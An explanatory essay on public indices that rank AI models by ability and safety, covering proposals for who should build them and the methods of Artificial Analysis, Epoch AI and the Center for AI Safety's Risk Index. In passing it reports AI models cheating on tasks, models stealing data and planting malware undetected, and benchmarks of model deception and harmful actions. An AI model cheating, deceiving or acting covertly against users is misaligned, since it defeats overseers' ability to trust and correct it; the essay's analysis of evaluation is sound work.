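# Public indices that rank AI models by reasoning and safety, and who should build them

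## What a public index of AI models is, and who has proposed one

A public index of AI models is a table of scores that anyone can use to compare models. Some indices average the results of many tests into one number. Others publish letter grades from a panel of experts, or count the votes of ordinary users. Buyers consult these indices when choosing a model, and some people now want to give them legal weight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a US standards body to test "frontier" models, with a set of benchmarks to define which models qualify, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

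Before writing "models scoring above 60" into a rule or a purchasing requirement, an official would need to know which questions the testers asked, how they ran the model, how they added up the results and who paid them. Nobody can check the score without that information, whereas an accountant can check a threshold based on spending or revenue. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports a proposal that uses such thresholds. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the Trump administration to withhold federal contracts from companies whose models fail a security review. The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

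### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Microsoft, for example, uses HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask a model for harmful material, and records how often the model produces it.

The harness is the software around the model during a test, which sets its instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. The Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study*, a Canadian project, tested 11 models on practical tasks using one harness, the Inspect ReAct agent. A different harness might well have changed the scores.

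A composite index combines several benchmarks, each with its own weight, into a single score. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave equal weight to four categories (agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability) in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

The same release shows the effect of saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests with harder ones, and The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50. A rule for "models above 60" would have covered the leaders under the old version and no models under the new one, although no model had become weaker. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* has since listed version 5.0.1, built from nine tests. A rule that names a score must therefore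 also name the version, and somebody has to keep the rule up to date.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Microsoft downloads most of its test questions from public repositories, and the same files can easily end up in a training set. The usual remedy is a held-out test set, which testers keep from developers. For example, Artificial Analysis keeps AA-Briefcase, its test of long business tasks, private. But outsiders cannot inspect a private test for bad questions.

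An index is captured when it comes to favour the companies whose models it ranks, whether through money, access, staff or influence over the rules. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, saw this danger in a reported plan for a working group of officials and industry executives, because the companies under review would help to design the review.

### Ability, safety and conduct

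Rankings that look alike may measure quite different things. The Artificial Analysis index measures a model's ability, while a safety ranking measures how a model behaves when harm is possible, or how well its safeguards hold. The security start-up Gray Swan launched one such safety ranking in December 2026, which found that models cheated on their tasks at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Other tables rate companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their conduct, so a company can lose marks even if its models don't change. The index's reviewers marked the industry down partly because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

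*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) offers some evidence that able models are not necessarily safe, which makes the distinction more important. Its comparison of ten models put them all between 0.86 and 0.92 on ability, but between 0.428 and 0.775 on a composite of safety indicators. I would treat these figures with caution. The comparison mixes test results with scores for disclosure, which is why the paper itself plays down its ranking of individual models. In addition, 13 of the 70 basic entries are estimates, and the narrow spread on ability may only mean that the ability tests had saturated. Still, an official who wants safe models should not use an ability score to judge safety.

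### The proposals, from 2023 to 2026

Frazier (2023) made an early and detailed proposal in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*. He based the consortium on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959 and whose crash-test ratings influence both car makers and buyers. Frazier argued that AI developers have a monopoly over the information that regulators need. The consortium would break that monopoly by writing tests, revising them as models improve, and publishing results on what models can do and on their benefits and risks to society.

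Frazier was open to a government, private or hybrid body building the index. He offered three ways to fund it. Insurers could pay, if a market for AI insurance develops. The largest developers could set up a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Or the money could come through the Federal Reserve, which funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without a yearly vote in Congress. Insurers would be better funders than a trust. Car insurers lose money when cars crash badly, so they have a reason to want honest ratings, whereas the companies being ranked would fund the trust and probably set its terms. Frazier also conceded that the comparison with cars is imperfect, because crashes are immediate and visible, while some harms from AI may take years to develop and puzzle even experts. Researchers can therefore check crash ratings against real injuries, which they cannot yet do for most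 AI safety scores.

In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2023) described a "Consumer Reports" for AI models, a trusted organisation that would test models on withheld datasets and issue standards or rankings. They said auditors typically perform an audit once and then discard it, and they wanted the same test to be run on every similar product. Common Sense Media (2023), an American advocacy group for children and families, announced ratings of AI products for safety, transparency, ethical use and impact, with OpenAI among the first companies to take part.

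Microsoft's June 2025 plan was narrower, but the company carried it out. Microsoft sells access to other developers' models, more than 1,900 at the time, and already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. Sarah Bird, its head of responsible AI, said a safety ranking would let customers "just directly shop and understand" what they were buying, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. Microsoft would build and pay for the ranking, and the company also profits when customers buy the models in it.

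Verdict reported that Microsoft's planned safety metric would use ToxiGen, the company's own test of implicit hate speech, and a test of weapons-related knowledge from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. When Liu (2025) announced the feature on 20 June in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, the main safety ranking used HarmBench instead, and the other two tests had moved to separate tables. Liu acknowledged that no single open benchmark covers all of model safety.

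The safety score is called "attack success rate", but Microsoft states that it uses direct prompts without attack strategies and switches off its own content filters. A good score means that a model tends to refuse plain requests for something harmful. A buyer can learn little from it about how the model responds to a determined user who disguises the request, and nothing about how the model behaves with the filters on.

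A month later the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, in which Jensen and Reynolds argued that neither companies nor the state should do the job. They drew on Alexis de Tocqueville's view that voluntary associations protect a democracy from despotism. They proposed that universities, non-profits and other civic groups write tests for particular fields, such as foreign policy, where an AI system might advise an analyst in a crisis to escalate. American foundations would pool money for several such projects, which would produce a set of specialised rankings rather than one table.

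Jensen and Reynolds want benchmarking to be free of government and industry interests, but their proposal partly conflicts with this principle because they also ask legislators to help fund the benchmarking and to test legal incentives for cooperation with AI firms. They acknowledge that civic groups can also be captured, citing research on how the Nazi party co-opted civil organisations in Weimar Germany. Money from several foundations, spread over several projects, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

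The Institute for Progress' *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (August 2025) gave government a much larger role. It proposed a federal office, which could begin inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to choose national priorities, commission tests from outside experts and host the public leaderboards. It budgeted $50 million for a 12-month pilot, with $5 million for each of five evaluations and $25 million for running the office. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* similarly asked for public money to go to outside benchmark makers, of which the foundation is one.

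But the federal office would mostly rank progress, and safety would be a minor part of its work. The proposal's worked example is a test of whether AI can predict the success of late-stage clinical trials from early data. The Institute for Progress counts adoption by leading AI companies as a sign of success, on the theory that developers improve whatever a prominent test measures. That criterion is sensible for a prize but would be strange for a safety index, because developers have a strong incentive to adopt the tests on which they look good.

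Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes a national security testing scheme in which federal agencies define the risks, outside evaluators build and run the tests, and developers provide access to their models before release. It calls the evaluators the "backbone" of the scheme. Scale is one of these evaluators and works for governments, businesses and the leading model developers, so the proposal would expand the market for its own services, and some of the developers being tested would be its customers. The argument may still be right, because general ability tests do not show whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, and agencies have expertise on that question that private testers lack. The government would receive the findings and share them with other agencies and industry, but the framework does not include a public table.

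### Reasoning and safety in one index

No government, research institute or AI developer appears to have proposed a single public score that combines general reasoning with safety, though several near matches exist.

Microsoft's marketplace comes closest, showing separate scores for quality and safety. Its quality index is the average accuracy on eight datasets covering reasoning, science, coding, general knowledge and tool use, on a scale from zero to one. A chart plots the two scores against each other, and Liu describes using it to find either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best model that meets a chosen safety threshold.

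The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, merges its results into one grade from A to F, with reliability and safety among six components. Its reliability component measures how much a model's answers vary on repetition, not whether they are correct. In February 2025 CalypsoAI, a security company, published a ranking with a "risk-to-performance" ratio. It produced the ranking with the testing product it was launching at the time (Help Net Security, *CalypsoAI Security Leaderboard offers safety ranking of major GenAI models*, 2025). In *The missing column*, published in a personal newsletter, fargento made the plainest request for a second number, complaining that developers announce each new model with ability scores but no comparable figure for whether it lies or cheats.

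Reasoning and safety scores are better kept separate because, in an average, a gain in coding skill can make up for a greater readiness to help with a crime. The same knowledge can also count for a model in one score and against it in the other. Microsoft's quality index includes a chemistry test, while one of its safety tables treats knowledge related to chemical weapons as a danger. A model that learns more chemistry may well do better on the first and worse on the second, and no choice of weights settles whether it has improved overall.

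### Who could build it

**Developers** know their models best and have the staff and computers to test them, but they would be evaluating their own models. Fortune (2026) described incidents in which AI models stole data and planted malware without anyone detecting it at the time. The public learned of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, and nothing guarantees that they will disclose future ones.

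**An industry body** could set one method for everybody. ProMarket points to the voluntary film ratings that American studios set up when local theatres enforced a patchwork of vague prohibitions. But the industry body's members would pay for the ratings and write the rules. A hospital that buys a language model also can't check its rating as easily as a parent can check a film's rating by watching the film.

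**Independent testers** have less to gain from a flattering result, but they depend on others for money, computing power and access. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A tester is even less independent when the developer picks and pays it, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a neutral body assign the auditors. Tests are already plentiful. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. Testers also need political trust, and Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective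 altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

**Government** could compel access to models and fund the work through taxes, but so far it has often done neither in public view. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the law. Security agencies also have reasons to keep results secret, which prevents buyers from using them to compare models. Britain's AI Safety Institute once published results for five models without naming them, as Stanford CRFM noted, and the White House does not plan to release the details of its framework for testing models' cyber risks, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

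## Two indices of general ability: Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, each publish a single score for a model's general ability. Neither builds the models it ranks. Artificial Analysis runs the same nine tests on every model and takes a weighted average to produce its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI produces its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by estimating each model's ability from results on many tests, though most models have been run on only some of them. Both methods involve choices that can change which model ranks first, and readers can't see those choices in the final score.

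### The nine tests in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on 27 October. A quarter of the weight goes to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. In that order, the tests are:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Who made it | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Complete tasks from long business projects with thousands of files | Artificial Analysis | Yes |
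| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps | Zapier | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | Surge AI | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept the change | Cognition | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do software, data and security tasks from a command line | Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors | No |
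| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks from a command line | Stanford researchers with the Terminal-Bench team | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | The CritPt authors | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions, or decline when it doesn't know | Artificial Analysis | Yes, apart from a public sample |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer hard academic questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | No |

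At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three tests, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each.

Little of the index measures reasoning on its own. HLE-Diamond is the only test with questions labelled as reasoning, and they make up half of its 1,000 questions, or 5% of the index. Adding the physics problems and the questions about long documents, which also demand a good deal of reasoning, would bring the share to 20%. The two leading models tied at 78% on the labelled questions, so Claude's lead of 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond as a whole came entirely from the knowledge questions. The coding and office tests also require reasoning, but their scores depend on knowledge, skill with tools and the quality of the finished document as well, so a model could gain ten points on them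 without reasoning any better.

Artificial Analysis made two of the nine tests itself, which carry 30% of the weight, and took the rest from outside suppliers. Some of these suppliers have products of their own. Zapier sells software that automates office work, and Cognition sells a coding agent. They probably know better than a testing company what good work in their field looks like, but they may also care which models do well. Artificial Analysis's score on a supplier's test may differ from the supplier's own score. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives the model text extracted from each document, whereas Surge AI gives it the original file, and the two use different AI judges. A buyer therefore can't directly compare their GDP.pdf scores for the same model.

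AI models also do much of the marking. An OpenAI model is the only AI judge on GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together account for 45% of the index's weight. OpenAI models also hold second and third place in the index. The choice of judge probably matters little on AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, because the judge only compares an answer with one already known to be correct. FrontierCode leaves more room for favouritism, since the judge applies a list of quality criteria in addition to the automatic checks. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family, though a single judge from the panel decides each point.

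The published score describes a model at one effort setting, but developers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into a problem. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, and its cost rose from $0.98 to $10.04 per task. At low effort it scored just below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which scored 36 at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. A rule based on the index would therefore have to specify the effort setting as well as the model version. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its model, as most customers use it, falls below the rule's threshold.

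### How weights choose the winner

Suppose an index has two tests. Model A scores 70 on the first and 40 on the second, and model B scores 50 and 58. With equal weights, A ranks first, 55 to 54. If the first test gets 40% of the weight and the second gets 60%, A's score falls to 52 and B's rises to 54.8, so B ranks first. A ranks first only if the first test gets more than about 47% of the weight, and the test results don't determine what that weight should be.

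The top scores on the Intelligence Index are close enough for this to matter. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode and trails it by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test has 15% of the weight, so the two differences cancel out. If Artificial Analysis had left out FrontierCode and doubled the weight of Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude would have lost 1.2 points relative to Astra, slightly more than its published lead of one point. The published scores are rounded, so the real lead may be a little larger or smaller. Someone who cares more about science than software could reasonably rank Astra first.

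The eight-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in sixth place, is much less likely to reverse under different weights. An index publisher can show which differences depend on the weights by recalculating the ranking under many plausible sets of them and reporting the best and worst place each model reaches. "First to second" would be a fairer description of the two leaders than 58 and 57. It would also be more useful in a purchasing rule, which could treat models with overlapping ranges as equals.

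Equal weighting is also a choice, because each subject's share of the index depends on how the categories are drawn. Artificial Analysis gives each of its four categories a quarter of the weight. If it merged coding and science, which both rely heavily on command-line tasks, and weighted the resulting three categories equally, coding and science together would drop from 50% of the index to 33%.

### Why open-weight models fell behind

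A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Under version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap is 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, counts as open-weight. But its developer had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

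Version 5 was also the first in which private questions or answers made up most of the index, at 60%. So one possible explanation is that the training data of open-weight models contained many of the old public questions, which made the models look better than they were. The other is that Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tasks, and the new mix happens to suit closed models.

The scores on individual tests fit the second explanation better. If contamination had inflated the open models' scores, the gap should be widest on the private tests. Artificial Analysis reports that it is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions anyone can download. Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, these two tests account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public, Kimi beats every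 other model.

A supporter of the contamination theory could fairly reply that Terminal-Bench-Science is too new to have leaked into training data, so it works like a private test for now. That doesn't help much with HLE-Diamond, which is a cleaned-up selection from an older public exam.

Part of the widening comes from the removal of easy questions. The physics test now uses only 40 of CritPt's 70 problems, because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and Kimi scores 45%. If both models could solve all 30 of the removed problems, they would score 84% and about 69% on the full set. Removing those problems would then have widened the gap from 15 points to 27 without any change in either model's ability at physics. Artificial Analysis also removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience.

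GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort under version 4.3, and 20 points higher under version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference grew from 20 points to 29. Contamination is unlikely to explain these increases, because a model has the same training data at every effort setting. The new tests seem to spread scores out more in general. If the open-weight gap had doubled, as the difference for Sol did, it would have grown from 3 points to 6, but it grew to 12. Something else must explain the other 6 points, perhaps the new science tasks, on which most open-weight models scored under 10%.

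Images may also have contributed. The older version of Humanity's Last Exam that Artificial Analysis ran had only text questions, while 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond come with an image. A model that can't read images receives only the text of those questions, but it is still scored on all 1,000.

None of this rules out contamination, because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks and their secrecy at the same time. To isolate its effect, a tester would have to compare public and private questions of equal difficulty within one test. AA-Omniscience now allows this comparison, because Artificial Analysis has published a sample of its questions, adjusted so that models perform about equally well on the public and private parts. If a future model does much better on the public part, that would suggest contamination.

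### How a weak model can change the winner

An index builder has to normalise test results, which means putting them on a common scale, before adding them together. Most of the tests in the Intelligence Index already produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which rises when a model's work beats another model's in a paired comparison. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has the highest rating at 1812, therefore gets 0.656 out of 1.

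A common alternative is min-max normalisation, which gives the worst model on each test 0 and the best model 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores depend on which models are in the table, which is a problem. For example, an evaluator might score models A, B and C on two equally weighted tests, then add a fourth model, D, which does badly.

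| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Index without D | Index with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| D | 50 | 0 | – | 0.13 |

Without D, model B leads. Scores on the second test run from 40 to 70, so B's 20-point advantage over A is two-thirds of the range. D's score of zero widens the range to 70 points, so the same advantage is less than a third of it. On the first test, D falls between the other models and doesn't change the range, so A keeps its full advantage there. A now leads, although D comes last and no other model's raw scores have changed. Statisticians call this rank reversal.

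In a public index, a developer could exploit this by submitting a deliberately poor model to stretch the range on a test where its main product is weak. Adding a small model to the table or removing an old one can also change the range by accident.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study of dangerous abilities in 18 models, uses min-max normalisation for its capability score and takes the lowest and highest values from the models tested. Scores ran from 72.0 to 98.2 on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, and from 6.7 to 86.7 on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Because the HumanEval range is narrower, one extra point on HumanEval raises the capability score three times as much as one extra point on AIME. Most models had nearly mastered HumanEval, and the method exaggerated the small differences that remained.

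The smallest Llama model sets the bottom of the HumanEval range. Without it, the lowest score would be 78.7, and each HumanEval point would count for about a third more. Each AIME point would count the same as before, because another model tied for the lowest score there.

The weights of individual tests in that study also differ more than they seem to. Shanghai AI Lab bases half of the capability score on general tests and half on tests in the field under study, with equal weights inside each half. For cyber attacks, each of the four specialist tests counts for 12.5% of the score, while each of the around a dozen general tests counts for between 4% and 5%.

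A fixed range avoids rank reversal. Artificial Analysis always measures AA-Briefcase ratings against 500 and 2,500 and freezes a model's rating when it joins the index, so adding a model doesn't change older scores. But the choice of range acts as a weight. With a range of 1,000 points instead of 2,000, every Elo point would count double. A fixed range also goes out of date, because a model that passed 2,500 would get no credit for improving further. Artificial Analysis says it may change the reference points as models progress.

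### How Epoch AI compares models that took different tests

A weighted average works only if every model has taken every test. Epoch AI rarely has complete results, because it combines its own test runs with results that others have published. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a copy of Epoch AI's data from April 2026 with about 165 models and 1,470 results, or roughly nine per model. If Epoch AI averaged each model's available results, a model that had taken only easy tests would get a misleadingly high score.

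Epoch AI uses item response theory instead, a method that statisticians developed for school and psychological tests. It treats a score as the product of the model's ability and the test's difficulty. In the standard logistic form, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and e is the constant 2.718. When a model's ability equals the difficulty of the test, the formula gives 0.5. The slope measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 0.73, and a model two units above scores 0.88. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 0.95. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the formula's results closest to all the recorded scores.

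An invented example shows how this makes results from different tests comparable. Model A took only an easy test and scored 88%, while model B took only a hard test and scored 50%. These scores can't be compared directly, but model C took both tests and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, C's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test, so the tests are two units apart. A's score puts its ability two units above the difficulty of the easy test, which is the difficulty of the hard test. B's score puts its ability at that same level, so the two models are equally able despite their different scores.

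The example also shows that contamination in one model can distort the scores of models that were not contaminated. Suppose C had seen some of the easy questions in training, and would otherwise have scored only 50% on that test. Without this contamination, the two tests would be one unit apart instead of two, and A would be one unit better than B. With 165 models, no single one has that much influence. But if many models have seen the same test, it will look easier than it is, and any model that has not seen it will get too low a score.

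The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale with the freezing and boiling points of water. An ECI score of 140 is halfway between those two models. Gringras and Salahshoor quote Epoch AI's warning that the absolute values "are meaningless by themselves", and interpret only the differences between models. In their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, a difference of 7.9, or about two-fifths of the distance between the two fixed points.

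This design handles saturation better than an average does. Artificial Analysis has to replace a saturated test, which breaks the link with older scores. Epoch AI can keep the old test in the ECI, where it still helps to place weaker models, and add harder ones for the leaders. Artificial Analysis evidently sees the need for scores that can be compared over time, because it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track ability on one continuous scale.

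### Errors, settings and specialists

An ECI score is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on which tests the model was given. Suppose the slope is 1 and a test result could be wrong by three percentage points. That error shifts the estimated ability by about 0.12 units for a model that scores 50%, but by about 0.6 units for one that scores 95%, because the curve is nearly flat there and a large change in ability barely changes the score. The error should therefore be largest for new models at the top, which may have only a few results on hard tests and are the models officials care about most. Epoch AI originally left models from before 2023 out of the index because it had too few results for them and feared that noisy estimates would mislead people.

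Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't remove differences caused by method. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and publishes the spread of the results. Anthropic claimed 65% on that test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to test settings but can't be sure, because those who run benchmarks often don't publish the prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) that they used. The ten-point gap is far larger than the published margin, so an error bar around a benchmark score shows only how stable the result is under one set of conditions.

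Settings can also distort results at the bottom of the table. Three weak models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they hadn't followed the required answer format and Epoch AI gives no points for badly formatted answers.

When results come from elsewhere, Epoch AI relies on the test's creators to check them and acknowledges that it knows less about how they were produced. When a model has several results on one test, the ECI uses the highest, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. That makes sense if the aim is to measure a model's best performance, but it favours models that people have tested many times, because more attempts give more chances of an unusually high result. The Intelligence Index lists each effort setting separately, which is more useful to a buyer who has to pay for the effort.

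Specialised models fare badly on the ECI because the index gives each model a single ability value. Gringras and Salahshoor list five groups of tests behind it: coding, mathematics, work as an agent, general knowledge and writing. A model trained to write software might score very well on the coding tests and poorly on the rest. No single value can match both sets of results, so the ECI gives the model one in between, which makes it look mediocre at everything. The index is even less suited to a model trained for medicine or law, since none of the five groups directly measures its field. A hospital that used the ECI to choose a diagnostic model might reject the best one.

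The ECI has no published list of weights, but the selection of tests effectively weights some abilities more than others. If mathematics tests greatly outnumbered writing tests, "general ability" would mean mostly mathematical ability. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to check how much their results depended on this by giving the five groups different weights, but they did not report that check.

The organisations also differ in how openly they report their funding. Epoch AI says that philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, and that some projects have dedicated grants or are commissioned. Artificial Analysis is a company, and its announcement of version 5 gives the cost of running each leading model to the cent, but not who paid for the runs. The omission matters because AI developers are natural customers for a testing company.

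### One question, three rankings

In an audit that first appeared in May 2026 and that they have since revised, Gringras and Salahshoor used several rankings to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. They collected 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields, and compared the model in each paper with the best one available at the time. They used the ECI as their main scale, then repeated the comparison with the Intelligence Index and with the Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

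On all three scales, the median paper tested a model that was behind the best one available, and the gap grew over time. On the ECI, the median gap was 10.45 points and grew by about 4 points a year, though Gringras and Salahshoor's abstract still gives slightly higher figures. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the tests were instead run a year before publication, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the papers that do give a date, it is 3.52 points.

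A third finding did not hold on every index. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers that used a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of the weaker one, was already available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on the ECI, 111.89 points on Chatbot Arena and zero on the Intelligence Index.

The ECI difference had to be positive, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, because they included a paper in this comparison only if the other model had a higher ECI score. Only the other two scales could have contradicted the finding, and one of them, the Intelligence Index, did. The researchers don't know why. The index may have given both models the same score, their matching of model names may have assigned both to one entry, or the scales may differ in how far apart they place the models. The Intelligence Index comparison also rests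 on fewer papers, because the index covered only 55% of those in the audit.

Much of the ECI figure comes from one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers in this comparison, the weaker model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger one was GPT-4. Their release dates in the data are 90 days apart, just inside the limit. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the limit. When Gringras and Salahshoor used that date, the median fell from 12.63 to 8.54.

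Two indices can disagree in this way even when their overall correlation is high. ECI scores and Chatbot Arena ratings have a correlation of 0.93 across the 53 models that appear in both, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But that figure mostly reflects the large differences between old, weak models and new, strong ones. A purchasing decision or a legal threshold usually depends on two or three models with similar scores, and their order can easily differ between indices despite the high correlation. Before writing one of these indices into a rule, an official could check which models would fall on the other side of the line if the rule used a different index. If many would, the choice of index is itself a policy decision.

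## Scoring safety: the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

Neither the Intelligence Index nor the ECI measures safety. A dashboard that covers both ability and harm appeared in late 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it ranks models in three separate tables, for text tasks, vision tasks and risk. The score in the risk table, which the Center calls the Risk Index, runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a safer model.

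The Center runs the tests itself, so it avoids Epoch AI's problem with results from unknown settings. Each of the two ability tables averages five tests. The text tests cover coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text adventure games. The Center scores ability and risk separately, but its Risk Index combines quite different dangers into one number.

### Six tests and an average

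| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is at answering biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | How overconfident the model is on hard academic questions, comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy |
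| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give deliberately false answers |
| Machiavelli | Whether the model plans, exploits and deceives in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | How likely the model is to take intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

The first two tests concern people who misuse a model, while MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm concern the model's own conduct. If the Center takes a plain average, as its description suggests, each test contributes a sixth of the score, and a third comes from behaviour in fictional settings. None of the six specifically tests whether a model will help with cyber attacks. This is a noticeable gap, since Google named cybersecurity as an area of risk in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

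The Center also helped create many of the tests in the index. It made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, and its researchers helped write MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests. They probably understand the flaws of these tests better than anyone, but they may also be slow to drop a test that has stopped working. The Center asks the public for donations for its AI safety research. If fundraising biased the index at all, the bias would probably be towards alarming scores, whereas a developer has a reason to make its own model look safe.

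When the index launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led both ability tables but came ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on ability. Both companies have released newer models since, so buyers shouldn't rely on that order now.

The Risk Index averages six tests that measure different things, so a score of 33.6 doesn't mean that the model causes harm a third of the time. A model could get 33.6 by scoring 33.6 on every test, or by scoring zero on three tests and 67.2 on the other three. The average doesn't show which tests had the high scores, and that matters a great deal to someone worried about virology.

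A model can have a respectable average on HELM Safety, a set of five tests that Stanford CRFM runs, despite a low score on one of them. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 but scored 0.40 on HarmBench. All six models with results scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests, so those tests barely separate the models, yet they make up 80% of the average. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Grok-4 by 0.58 on HarmBench but by only 0.14 overall.

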